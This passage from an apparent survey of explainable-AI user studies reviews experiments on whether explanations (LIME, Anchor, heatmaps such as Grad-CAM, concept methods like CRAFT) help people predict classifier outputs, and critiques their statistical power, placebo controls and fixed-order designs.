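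The players' existing expertise accounts for the 25% they scored at the start, and presumably for a similar share of the later puzzles. It could account for more if the later puzzles happened to suit them better. Random assignment evens out difficulty over many puzzles, but there were only four per concept in each phase. No two players had the same concepts, so nobody can compare players who took the same sets in different orders to check whether one set was easier.

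Schut and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with neural networks instead of people. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero either on positions that illustrated one concept or on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The network improved significantly more with the concept positions, so they taught it something that good play in general did not. That makes it more plausible that the grandmasters also learned something specific, but a network that trains on the same positions for 50 rounds is a poor guide to what a person learns from seeing each solution once.

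The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations as well as its moves. A continuation shows what a move is meant to achieve, and Schut and colleagues describe it as an explanation of the concept. Their study can't show how much the players learned from the moves and how much from the continuations.

### The same examples for the same time

Measuring what an explanation adds to examples requires a control group that studies the same examples, with the model's answers, for the same length of time. In the VQA experiment, the people who got feedback but no explanations nearly meet this requirement, but the paper doesn't report whether they spent as long on each image as those who also had a heatmap to interpret. A stricter test would equalise the time, show explanations only during training, and include enough people to detect a gain of a few points.

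For the chess study, the equivalent group would study the same positions for the same time but see only AlphaZero's first move. If this group improved as much as the players who saw whole continuations, the continuations would have added nothing. Measuring what the first moves taught would require another group that studied the same positions for the same time without seeing any solutions.

There are few world champions, but each could serve as his own control. A player could attempt puzzles on six concepts, study AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles on three of the concepts, spend equal time reviewing the other puzzles without solutions, and then take a test on all six concepts. A new habit of looking for strange moves would raise his scores on all six, while learning particular concepts would raise them only on the three he had studied with solutions.

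## Five explanation methods against the same examples unexplained

Hase and Bansal (2020) compared people's predictions of a model from the same examples with and without explanations. They tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data and found two statistically significant improvements. But with about four people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed other useful improvements.

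### The two tests

The experiment was the first to combine four of the controls introduced above: separate items for explaining and testing, a baseline of unexplained examples, error balancing, and a required answer on every item.

One task model labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83.49% of the time.

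In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with their true labels, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new items without being able to look back at the examples. They then repeated both steps with explanations added to the examples.

The counterfactual test had no study phase. People saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label and the model's output, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of each. They then did this again with an explanation of the model's output on the original input. A program made the edits by changing one to three values at random in the tabular data and replacing up to about five words with related ones in the reviews. Some edited reviews read oddly, but Hase and Bansal wanted to cover unusual inputs too, since a model will give some output for them.

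In the forward test, people had to remember what they had learned from the explanations, and some reported that this was hard. In the counterfactual test, they could read the explanation while they answered.

### The five methods

One of the reviews read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The model labelled it positive. The edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", got a negative label. People had to predict that change with the help of one of these explanations:

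- **LIME** listed five words with their weights, plus a starting value that didn't depend on them. The starting value was strongly positive (0.91) and every weight was below 0.04 in size. Three of the five words had changed, but their weights gave no reason to expect a different label.
- **Anchor** looks for a rule of the form "if these words are present, the model will very probably give the same output". Its rule for this review was the single word "bittersweet". The edit had removed that word, so the rule no longer applied.
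- **Decision Boundary** finds a similar input that gets the opposite output and shows the edits that lead to it one at a time. It found a negative version with the words "sappy", "link" and "unique", and people had to judge whether the edited review resembled it in the ways that mattered.
- **Prototype** is a classifier that compares each input with stored training examples and gives it the class of the closest one. The explanation consists of that example and the features that made it a close match. Here it was a favourable review of a different film, with no words marked as important.
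- **Composite** combined the other four, with only the last step of the Decision Boundary explanation.

Only seven of 13 answers to this item were correct after people had seen explanations, and no method improved on its first-round score.

Explanations worked better for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had labelled positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given "sucks" a modest negative weight and "funny" and "moment" positive weights, so a reader could infer that the label would stay positive. Among people who had LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six.

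### What changed when people saw explanations

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with a different method and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Each of the ten combinations of method and dataset had at least three full tests, and they assigned the extra participants to Composite.

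The table gives the change in accuracy from the first round to the second, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The two significant changes are in bold.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
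| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

The columns divide the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by kind of data (text or tabular) and by test (forward or counterfactual). LIME's gain on tabular data therefore combines both tests, and LIME may not have helped in each. Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test combines both kinds of data, and Prototype may not have helped with each.

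The baselines are well above the 50% expected from guessing. On tabular data, people were about 21 points above chance before seeing any explanation. LIME added about half that, which was 38% of the possible improvement. On text, even the best result was poor. Hase and Bansal report it as 66.47%, the baseline plus Composite's gain of 3.80 points.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) misreads these numbers, giving 81.9% as people's accuracy with LIME in forward simulation. That figure is the tabular baseline plus LIME's 11.25 points, so it includes the counterfactual test. The paper also trained a program to predict the model's outputs, and the program, like people, did better with LIME than with Anchor. But the program received the explanation of each item it had to predict, which people in the forward test never saw. LIME's explanation comes close to giving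 the output away, and the program reached 100% accuracy after 100 training examples. Its better results with LIME are therefore weak evidence that LIME teaches people more than Anchor does.

### How to read the other eighteen results

The non-significant results for the other methods mean only that the data are compatible with no effect. The data may be just as compatible with a useful effect, so these results don't show that the methods don't work. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of an effect but never evidence that there is none.

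The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for LIME on text runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so LIME might have helped people with film reviews almost as much as it seemed to help with tabular data, or it might have made their predictions considerably worse.

An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often call an experiment underpowered if this is below 80%, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). The interval for LIME on text implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, from which the power follows:

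- A true gain of 5 points would be significant about 18% of the time.
- A true gain of 10 points would be significant about 53% of the time.
- Only a true gain of about 14 points would be significant 80% of the time.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Hase and Bansal calculated them by repeatedly resampling the participants and items in each condition. With only about four people to resample, this method tends to understate how much people differ.

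The difference between LIME's gains on tabular data and on text could be due to chance. The gains differ by 10.3 points, but the interval for that difference is about 13 points either way if the two groups are independent. So although only the tabular gain is significant, the results don't show that LIME works on tabular data but not on text.

A larger experiment shows how to get stronger evidence of no effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that supposedly decided the class. The researchers varied how much of the marked region was correct, from 100% down to 55%, with about 50 people at each level. They chose this sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. They also ran a second test to see whether they could rule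 out a drop of 10 points or more.

Two of Baer and colleagues' comparisons were not significant. When correctness fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with an interval from a drop of 7.0 to a rise of 3.2. They could rule out a 10-point drop and concluded that there was no meaningful difference. When correctness fell from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with an interval from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. They called that result inconclusive.

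By this standard, Hase and Bansal's experiment provides little evidence about small gains. All 18 of the non-significant intervals include a gain of 5 points, and 16 include a gain of 10. The other two, for Prototype and Composite in the forward test, end at about 7 and 6 points. They are the experiment's best evidence that an explanation did not help much.

Hase and Bansal warn that their intervals are wide and that the other methods may improve predictions after all. The intervals are wide partly because everyone saw the same items within each dataset, which made the conditions comparable but meant that each extra participant added less information. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 126 quantitative user studies in the field and found that 111 reported no power analysis.

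### Two significant results out of twenty

The two significant results could be due to chance. If no explanation had any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce one significant result on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. These 20 tests aren't independent, because every response counts twice, so the true probability is uncertain.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a p-value must be below .0025. LIME's was .014 and Prototype's was .032, so both fail. They would still fail if the correction counted only the ten comparisons by dataset or the ten by type of test. Hase and Shen note the lack of a correction when they summarize the experiment in a later review of 70 papers on interpretability. Bonferroni is a strict standard, particularly for overlapping tests, so failing it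 doesn't show that the gains were due to chance.

Low power also exaggerates significant gains. With LIME on tabular data, an estimate had to be about 9 points or more to be significant. If the true gain was 5 points, any significant estimate would have been too high. The true effects could be modest, since the intervals start at 2.4 points for LIME and 1.0 for Prototype.

The Composite group is a partial check on the two successful methods, because its members saw explanations from both. In the counterfactual test they gained 7.36 points, not far from Prototype's 9.53. On tabular data they gained only 0.33, compared with 11.25 for people who saw LIME alone. The groups are too small to tell whether four explanations at once were too much to take in or LIME's gain was partly luck.

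### The effect of a second attempt

Everyone in the experiment predicted first without explanations and then with them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that this fixed order produces learning effects that could heavily bias the results. Practice alone might have improved people's predictions, or fatigue might have worsened them.

Neither Hase and Bansal's check for regression to the mean nor their statistical model accounts for the effect of practice. The model pulls unusually low first-round averages towards the overall average, so a group that started badly by chance distorts the results less.

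Participants had more experience by the second round, so Hase and Bansal go too far when they argue that any improvement must come from the explanations because nothing else changed. Their design does cancel out differences in ability, which matters a great deal in groups of four, and it removes differences in difficulty by using the same items in both rounds. Participants also weren't told whether their first answers were right, which limited what they could learn from the first attempt.

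Practice probably did not raise scores in the forward test by much. Averaged over the five methods and weighted by the number of responses, accuracy there changed by −0.1 points, so if practice had raised it by several points, the explanations must have lowered it by about as much. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with every method, by an average of 6.1 points. Explanations may help when people can read them while answering, as Hase and Bansal suggest for Prototype. But people may also do better the second time they compare a review with its edited version, or any text on the screen may make them look more carefully.

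This matters most for Prototype. The other four methods gained an average of 5.4 points in the counterfactual test, so Prototype's gain of 9.5 points was only about 4 points larger. LIME's result on tabular data is less affected, because the other methods gained an average of only 2.9 points there.

Adding a group that goes through both rounds without explanations would work better than reversing the order, since people can't forget an explanation they have already seen. That group's improvement would measure the effect of practice, and another group given placebo explanations would measure the effect of extra attention. Colin and colleagues instead gave each condition to different people.

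They also object that Hase and Bansal showed people the true labels, which they consider unnecessary and a possible source of bias. This criticism is weaker, because people saw the labels in both rounds, so the labels can't explain an improvement on their own. But they may have affected the baseline. Someone who sees the true label next to the model's output can tell which examples the model got wrong, and might work out some of its weaknesses without an explanation, which would leave less for the explanations to add.

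### Highly rated explanations

Asking people whether an explanation is good would take much less work than testing their predictions, so Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, but Composite produced no significant gain in accuracy. Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data, at 4.20, although it was the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

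In the more direct comparison, the rating someone gave an explanation did not significantly predict whether they then answered that counterfactual item correctly. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and on tabular data the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

These intervals are narrower than those for the explanation methods, but each covers a change of only one point on a seven-point rating scale. At the upper end of the intervals, the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 6 could be about 15 points of accuracy. Hase and Bansal therefore say they haven't shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. Their result is a reason not to use ratings in place of a prediction test until someone shows that the two are related.

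Newer experiments have found similar results. In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was at most 0.24 on average across the four groups. It was between 0.28 and 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly close to zero when they were not. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, people predicted the AI's behavior barely better than chance, but almost 40% of them agreed that they understood how it worked.

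In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, using the same fixed order of rounds as Hase and Bansal. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's written explanations in the second round, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. Having a second attempt could also have contributed to both increases.

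## The meta-predictor experiments of 2022

Colin and colleagues criticised the fixed order and true labels in Hase and Bansal's experiment, and ran their own without either. Their experiment, released in 2021 and published in 2022, had about 30 people per condition instead of four and tested six attribution methods on three image classifiers. Heatmaps from some of the methods improved people's predictions of two of the classifiers, but no method helped with the third.

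### Learning to predict the predictor

Colin and colleagues use the term "meta-predictor" for a person who learns to predict a classifier. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Each person saw no explanations, placebo heatmaps, or heatmaps from one of the six methods.

The experiment had three rounds. In each round, people studied five images with the classifier's answers, and with heatmaps if their group received them. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Over the three rounds, each person studied 15 images and made 21 predictions.

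Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned, so Colin and colleagues kept the round's five examples available during the test in what they call a reservoir. As an attention check, each test included one extra image copied from the reservoir, where its answer was still visible. They excluded anyone who got that image wrong, failed a quiz on the instructions, or failed a practice task that involved reading simple heatmaps. This left 723 people.

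Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents label leakage. Colin and colleagues imagine a heatmap that only encodes the classifier's answer. It would be useless in their design, because people already see the answer while they study and can't see the heatmap when they make predictions. A heatmap can raise the test score only if people learn something from it that applies to new images.

### The Utility score

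The score for an attribution method after *K* examples is a ratio of two accuracies:

Utility-*K* = accuracy after *K* examples with explanations / accuracy after the same *K* examples without explanations

*K* is 5, 10 or 15, depending on the round. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped, and a score below 1 means people did better without them.

The overall Utility score combines the three rounds. Colin and colleagues define it as the area under the curve of Utility-*K*, but their published scores match a simpler calculation, in which a group's average accuracy over the three tests is divided by the baseline group's average. For Grad-CAM, the method from the VQA experiment, the figures for the husky and wolf classifier are:

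- accuracy with Grad-CAM: (77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1) / 3 = 82.5%
- accuracy without explanations: (55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9) / 3 = 61.6%
- Utility: 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34

The simulatability gain is 20.9 percentage points. The same gain from a higher baseline would produce a lower Utility score, so Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare without the accuracies used to calculate them.

### Huskies, foxes and leaves

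The three classifiers represent three reasons for wanting an explanation, and Colin and colleagues handled prior knowledge differently for each.

The **huskies and wolves** task comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's work on LIME. The classifier learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. An explanation should help people discover this bias. Most people have some idea of what a wolf looks like, so Colin and colleagues used error balancing.

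Colin and colleagues used images of foxes to test whether explanations help people understand a good classifier's mistakes. The classifier, a ResNet-50 as in the robot experiments, had to tell kit foxes from red foxes. They chose these two species because the classifier confused them often enough for half of the images to be ones it misclassified.

The Leaves experiment tested whether people can learn a strategy that the classifier has discovered. The leaves came from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, that people can't tell apart by overall shape, so participants had to look at details such as veins and edges. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge, because they didn't expect online workers to be botany experts.

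Not controlling for prior knowledge of leaves doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, since participants who knew botany could end up in any of them. But it does affect how to interpret a gain in accuracy. If the classifier is usually right, people can predict it by learning to tell the leaves apart. The baseline group was 70% accurate after five examples and 79% after fifteen, so people could learn a lot without heatmaps. With a heatmap that draws attention to the veins, they may learn more about leaves without learning anything specific to this classifier. Hong and Roth found a similar effect with chains of thought.

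The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) mistakenly describes the leaf task as a test of whether people name the correct plant family, but the Utility formula compares people's answers with the classifier's output.

On the other two tasks, Colin and colleagues argue that any score above 50% reflects some understanding of the classifier's rules. That claim is too strong, because people may share the classifier's mistakes, as the simulators of Poché and colleagues did. A blurry photograph of a fox could fool both the classifier and a person, so some of the baseline group's 60% on foxes may come from shared mistakes.

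### Which heatmaps helped

Four of the six methods use the gradient for each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the classifier's score for a class. Saliency shows the size of the gradient, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 80 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a late layer of the network, which produces a coarser map. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

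The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three tests, with the Utility score in brackets. Results significantly above the baseline are in bold.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Placebo heatmap | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
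| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

Colin and colleagues first used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the eight groups differ at all. They did on huskies and wolves (*F*(7, 234) = 9.19, *p* < .001) and on leaves (*F*(7, 232) = 4.29, *p* < .001), but not on foxes (*F*(7, 233) = 1.26, *p* > .05). For the first two tasks, they then compared each method with the baseline using Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons:

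- On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM (*p* < .001), Occlusion (*p* = .01) and SmoothGrad (*p* = .034) helped.
- On leaves, Saliency (*p* = .004), SmoothGrad (*p* = .007) and Integrated Gradients (*p* = .03) helped.

These results are stronger than the two significant gains in Hase and Bansal's experiment, neither of which survives a correction for multiple tests.

SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant gain on both tasks. Saliency had the lowest accuracy of the six methods on huskies and wolves but nearly the highest on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes, because Saliency breaks up large areas such as the background of a photograph into speckles, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion are too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. This is plausible for huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM beat Saliency by 17 points, but Saliency's lead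 over Grad-CAM on leaves was only about two points, which could easily be chance.

Grad-CAM's success on huskies doesn't seem to come from people studying for longer. The Grad-CAM group took 169 seconds on average, while the averages for the other five methods ranged from 208 to 221 seconds.

On foxes, Saliency matched the baseline and the other five methods fell below it. These data rule out a wider range of effects than the text results in Hase and Bansal's experiment did. The six heatmap groups averaged 3.3 points below the baseline. The published averages and *F* value imply a 95% interval for this difference of about −7.6 to +1.1 points, assuming the groups were equal in size and equally variable. An average benefit of more than about one point is therefore unlikely. The uncertainty is greater for a single method, and Saliency could have helped by up to about 6 points.

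### The placebo heatmap

The placebo was a "bottom-up saliency map", which comes from research on human vision. It marks the parts of a picture that stand out on their own, without using the classifier. It is different from the Saliency method, which calculates its heatmap from the classifier.

Colin and colleagues included the placebo to check for an effect of extra effort. They found no sign of one and concluded, more boldly, that "giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, repeats that people predicted worse with the placebo than with no explanation.

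The scores don't establish this. The placebo group scored 3.0 points below the baseline on huskies and wolves and 3.8 points below it on foxes, but 1.6 points above it on leaves. Colin and colleagues report no test of these differences. The same estimate from the published *F* values gives the following 95% intervals:

| Task | Placebo minus baseline | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | −3.0 points | −10.2 to +4.1 |
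| Leaves | +1.6 points | −3.4 to +6.5 |
| Foxes | −3.8 points | −9.5 to +1.9 |

Combining the three, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of −1.2 points, with an interval from about −4.5 to +2.1. The placebo may have done some harm, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

The claim also treats an uninformative explanation as a wrong one. A map of what stands out in a photograph will often mark the animal, but the husky classifier relied on the background. If the placebo map marked the animal, it pointed people to the wrong part of the image, and a random pattern might have been less harmful. For a classifier that relies on the object that stands out most, the same map could be a fairly good explanation by accident.

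The placebo is more useful as evidence about effort. If seeing any heatmap made people more attentive, the placebo group should have done better than the baseline group. The combined interval is consistent with a benefit of up to about 2 points, while the significant gains ranged from 8 to 21 points, so extra effort can't account for most of those gains.

A stricter test compares the real heatmaps with the placebo directly. On huskies and wolves, the three successful methods beat the placebo by 15 to 24 points, well beyond chance. On leaves, SmoothGrad and Saliency beat it by about 8 points and Integrated Gradients by 6.7. By the same estimate, Tukey's test would require a difference of about 7.7 points, so SmoothGrad and Saliency would narrowly pass and Integrated Gradients would fail.

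### Faithfulness against usefulness

Researchers usually evaluate heatmaps without involving people. They measure faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the classifier used. Colin and colleagues mainly used a measure called Deletion, in which a program removes pixels from the image, from most to least important according to the heatmap, and records how quickly the classifier's score falls. A fast fall suggests that the pixels ranked highest in the heatmap mattered to the classifier.

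Deletion and two other faithfulness measures did not predict which heatmaps would help people. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The heatmaps on foxes were about as faithful as those on the other tasks, so a lack of faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that too much focus on faithfulness might even make heatmaps less useful. Their evidence for this is thin. Each task has only six methods, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Each Utility score is also uncertain by several points of accuracy. The faithfulness measures have problems too. For example, the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and this choice favours attribution methods that make the same replacement internally.

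The results show that a good faithfulness score is no substitute for a test with people. This is to be expected, because a complete list of a classifier's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody predict its answers. An explanation is useful only if people can learn it and it is accurate enough to be worth the effort.

Colin and colleagues therefore measured the complexity of the heatmaps by their compressed file size. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear on leaves. Complexity did not explain the fox result either, because the fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the others.

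### Where the classifier looked and what it saw

Colin and colleagues prefer to explain the fox result by saying that a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier used, but not which feature of that part it responded to. A highlighted patch of snow in a husky photograph is enough to reveal the rule, but when an ear is highlighted in a fox photograph, people still have to guess whether the classifier responded to its width, point or colour. Both species have ears in roughly the same place, so the heatmaps for the two answers look alike.

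To test this, they cut out the regions each method marked as most important and used a computer measure of visual similarity to compare the regions from the two classes. Higher scores mean the regions look more alike.

| Task | Similarity of the marked regions, range over the six methods |
|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.241 to 0.309 |
| Leaves | 0.277 to 0.440 |
| Foxes | 0.378 to 0.410 |

Across the 18 combinations of method and task, heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions were more alike, with a correlation of about −0.75. Colin and colleagues propose that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity.

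Similarity may well matter, but there is no sign of a fixed threshold. Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions on leaves, even though its score there (0.411) was slightly higher than any method's on foxes. The overall correlation also depends heavily on differences between the three tasks, which used different images and had different reasons for their errors.

A better test is to tell people what the classifier detected. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a paper with several of the same authors, did this with "concepts", which are recurring visual patterns in a classifier's internal activations. The method illustrates each concept with cropped images that activate it strongly, and marks where the concept appears in the image being explained. For a chainsaw, the concepts included the engine, the blade and the head of the person holding it.

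CRAFT did not help on foxes, which suggests that missing "what" information did not cause the failure there. Its Utility score was 0.87, below the baseline and all six attribution methods. An older concept method, ACE, scored 0.78. CRAFT did better on huskies and wolves, where it scored 1.53 with an average accuracy of 94.5%, and on leaves, where it scored 1.15.

This weakens the "where but not what" account but doesn't refute it, because CRAFT may have found concepts, such as "ear", that were still too broad to separate the species. A decisive test would need an explanation known to identify the right detail, for example one from a classifier deliberately trained to rely on ear shape.

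The fox errors may also be hard to learn by any method. The baseline group's accuracy was 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% in the three rounds, so it was no higher after ten more examples with answers. The baseline groups on the other two tasks improved by 7 to 9 points between the first round and the last. If the classifier confuses foxes for many small and unrelated reasons, no rule that people could learn from 15 photographs would predict its mistakes.

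### Later tests with the same design

According to Colin and colleagues, giving each condition to different people lets researchers test a new method later and compare it with the old results. They put the cost at about $50 per method for each task. Fel and colleagues tested concept methods on new groups and repeated the baseline, placebo and attribution figures from the earlier study in their results table.

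This saves money but gives up random assignment. The people who saw CRAFT's explanations were recruited later than the baseline group, and they may have been more careful or more experienced. Such a difference is unlikely to explain a 33-point lead on huskies and wolves, but it could easily explain a lead of a few points on leaves. The reuse has also led Müller to count the same heatmap results twice, citing both papers as evidence that heatmaps helped people learn to predict the leaf classifier.

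Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Among these, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found harm in at least one. Benefits were most consistent in tasks where people had to detect a bias, as in the husky task. Studies of why a classifier confuses similar classes consistently found no benefit.

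Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the design with new participants in every group, including the baseline, and had 465 people after screening. They replaced the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf images were no longer available. They compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, also called VisionLogic, which marks a region of the image only if blurring it switches off an internal feature that contributed to the classifier's answer.

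| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% (1.00) | 89.0% (1.00) | 85.7% (1.00) |
| Control heatmap | 63.0% (0.92) | 88.8% (1.00) | 79.7% (0.93) |
| CRAFT | 60.5% (0.89) | 89.4% (1.00) | 78.5% (0.92) |
| VisionLogic | **85.3% (1.25)** | 98.1% (1.10) | 83.8% (0.98) |

Only VisionLogic improved significantly on the baseline, and only on huskies and wolves (*p* = .03 after correction). On otters and beavers, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not than no explanation (*p* = .16). The baseline there was already 89%, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility score of only 1.12. Because many people scored close to 100%, Geng and colleagues used tests that don't assume normally distributed scores, and they criticise the earlier work on CRAFT for not checking that assumption.

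CRAFT's accuracy on huskies and wolves fell from 94.5% in the original test to 60.5% in the test by Geng and colleagues. They showed every method's regions as simple boxes to make the comparison fair, which may have caused part of the drop by removing much of what made CRAFT's explanations informative. The participants also differed. In both papers, the most successful method on huskies and wolves was the researchers' own, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be valuable.

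No method beat the baseline on foxes in this experiment either, but the result adds little to the original one. People predicted the classifier with 86% accuracy without explanations, compared with 60% in the original study. The classifier must have been much easier to predict on the new images, which left little room for explanations to help.

The control groups again did no better than the baseline groups, and none of the differences was significant after correction. The largest was a drop of 6 points on foxes (*p* = .14). However, the control groups' heatmaps may not have been placebos. Geng and colleagues call them bottom-up saliency maps, but they cite the paper that introduced Saliency, a real attribution method. If they used that method, they did not test whether an uninformative heatmap does harm.

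*ConSim* (2025) also separates studying explained examples from predicting new ones, but uses a language model as the meta-predictor. Neither *ConSim* nor the two follow-up experiments with people tested the six attribution methods on new participants. The evidence for gains from heatmaps on huskies and leaves therefore still comes from the original groups of about 30 people each.

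## Editing tools, ideal heatmaps and placebos: three further tests of attributions

In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps helped people predict the husky classifier but not the fox classifier, and Hase and Bansal found few clear gains from any method. The experiments may have been too weak to detect what people learned, the explanations may have contained little useful information, or people may have been unable to use the information they were given. Three more studies help distinguish these possibilities. One gave people much more practice with the model, one gave them an artificially good heatmap, and one compared real attributions with random numbers.

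### Editing fake hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had people predict how two models would sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People sort such reviews with only about 60% accuracy themselves, so they bring little useful prior knowledge. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the review, and it was 87.8% accurate. The other, a version of the neural network BERT, was 89.8% accurate.

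Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. They guessed the model's answer, saw it, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its answer. They could not change what the reviewer thought of the hotel. The model's answer and confidence updated as they typed. On training reviews, the explanation groups also saw highlighted words, which updated too. One test review followed every two training reviews, so people had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to about 225 texts.

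Each group had about 25 people. For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own word weights. For BERT, they came from LIME, Integrated Gradients, or a linear "student" model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. The student's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of a large set of TripAdvisor reviews. One group also saw lists of the 20 words with the strongest weights in the student model for each class.

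| Model and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
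| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6 points** |

Only the two results in bold differ clearly from those of the matching group without explanations. No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals for the gains are between 3 and 9 points, so large gains are unlikely. The scores are close to what people would get from their own judgment. Someone who judges 60% of the reviews correctly, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would agree on about 58% of them with a model that is 88% accurate (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12).

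Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because people could try out their ideas on the model and one of the models was linear. This design does make short training a less convincing explanation for the result. But the accuracy figure averages all 30 guesses, including the first, which everyone made before seeing any explanation. If people learned gradually, the average understates what they knew by the end.

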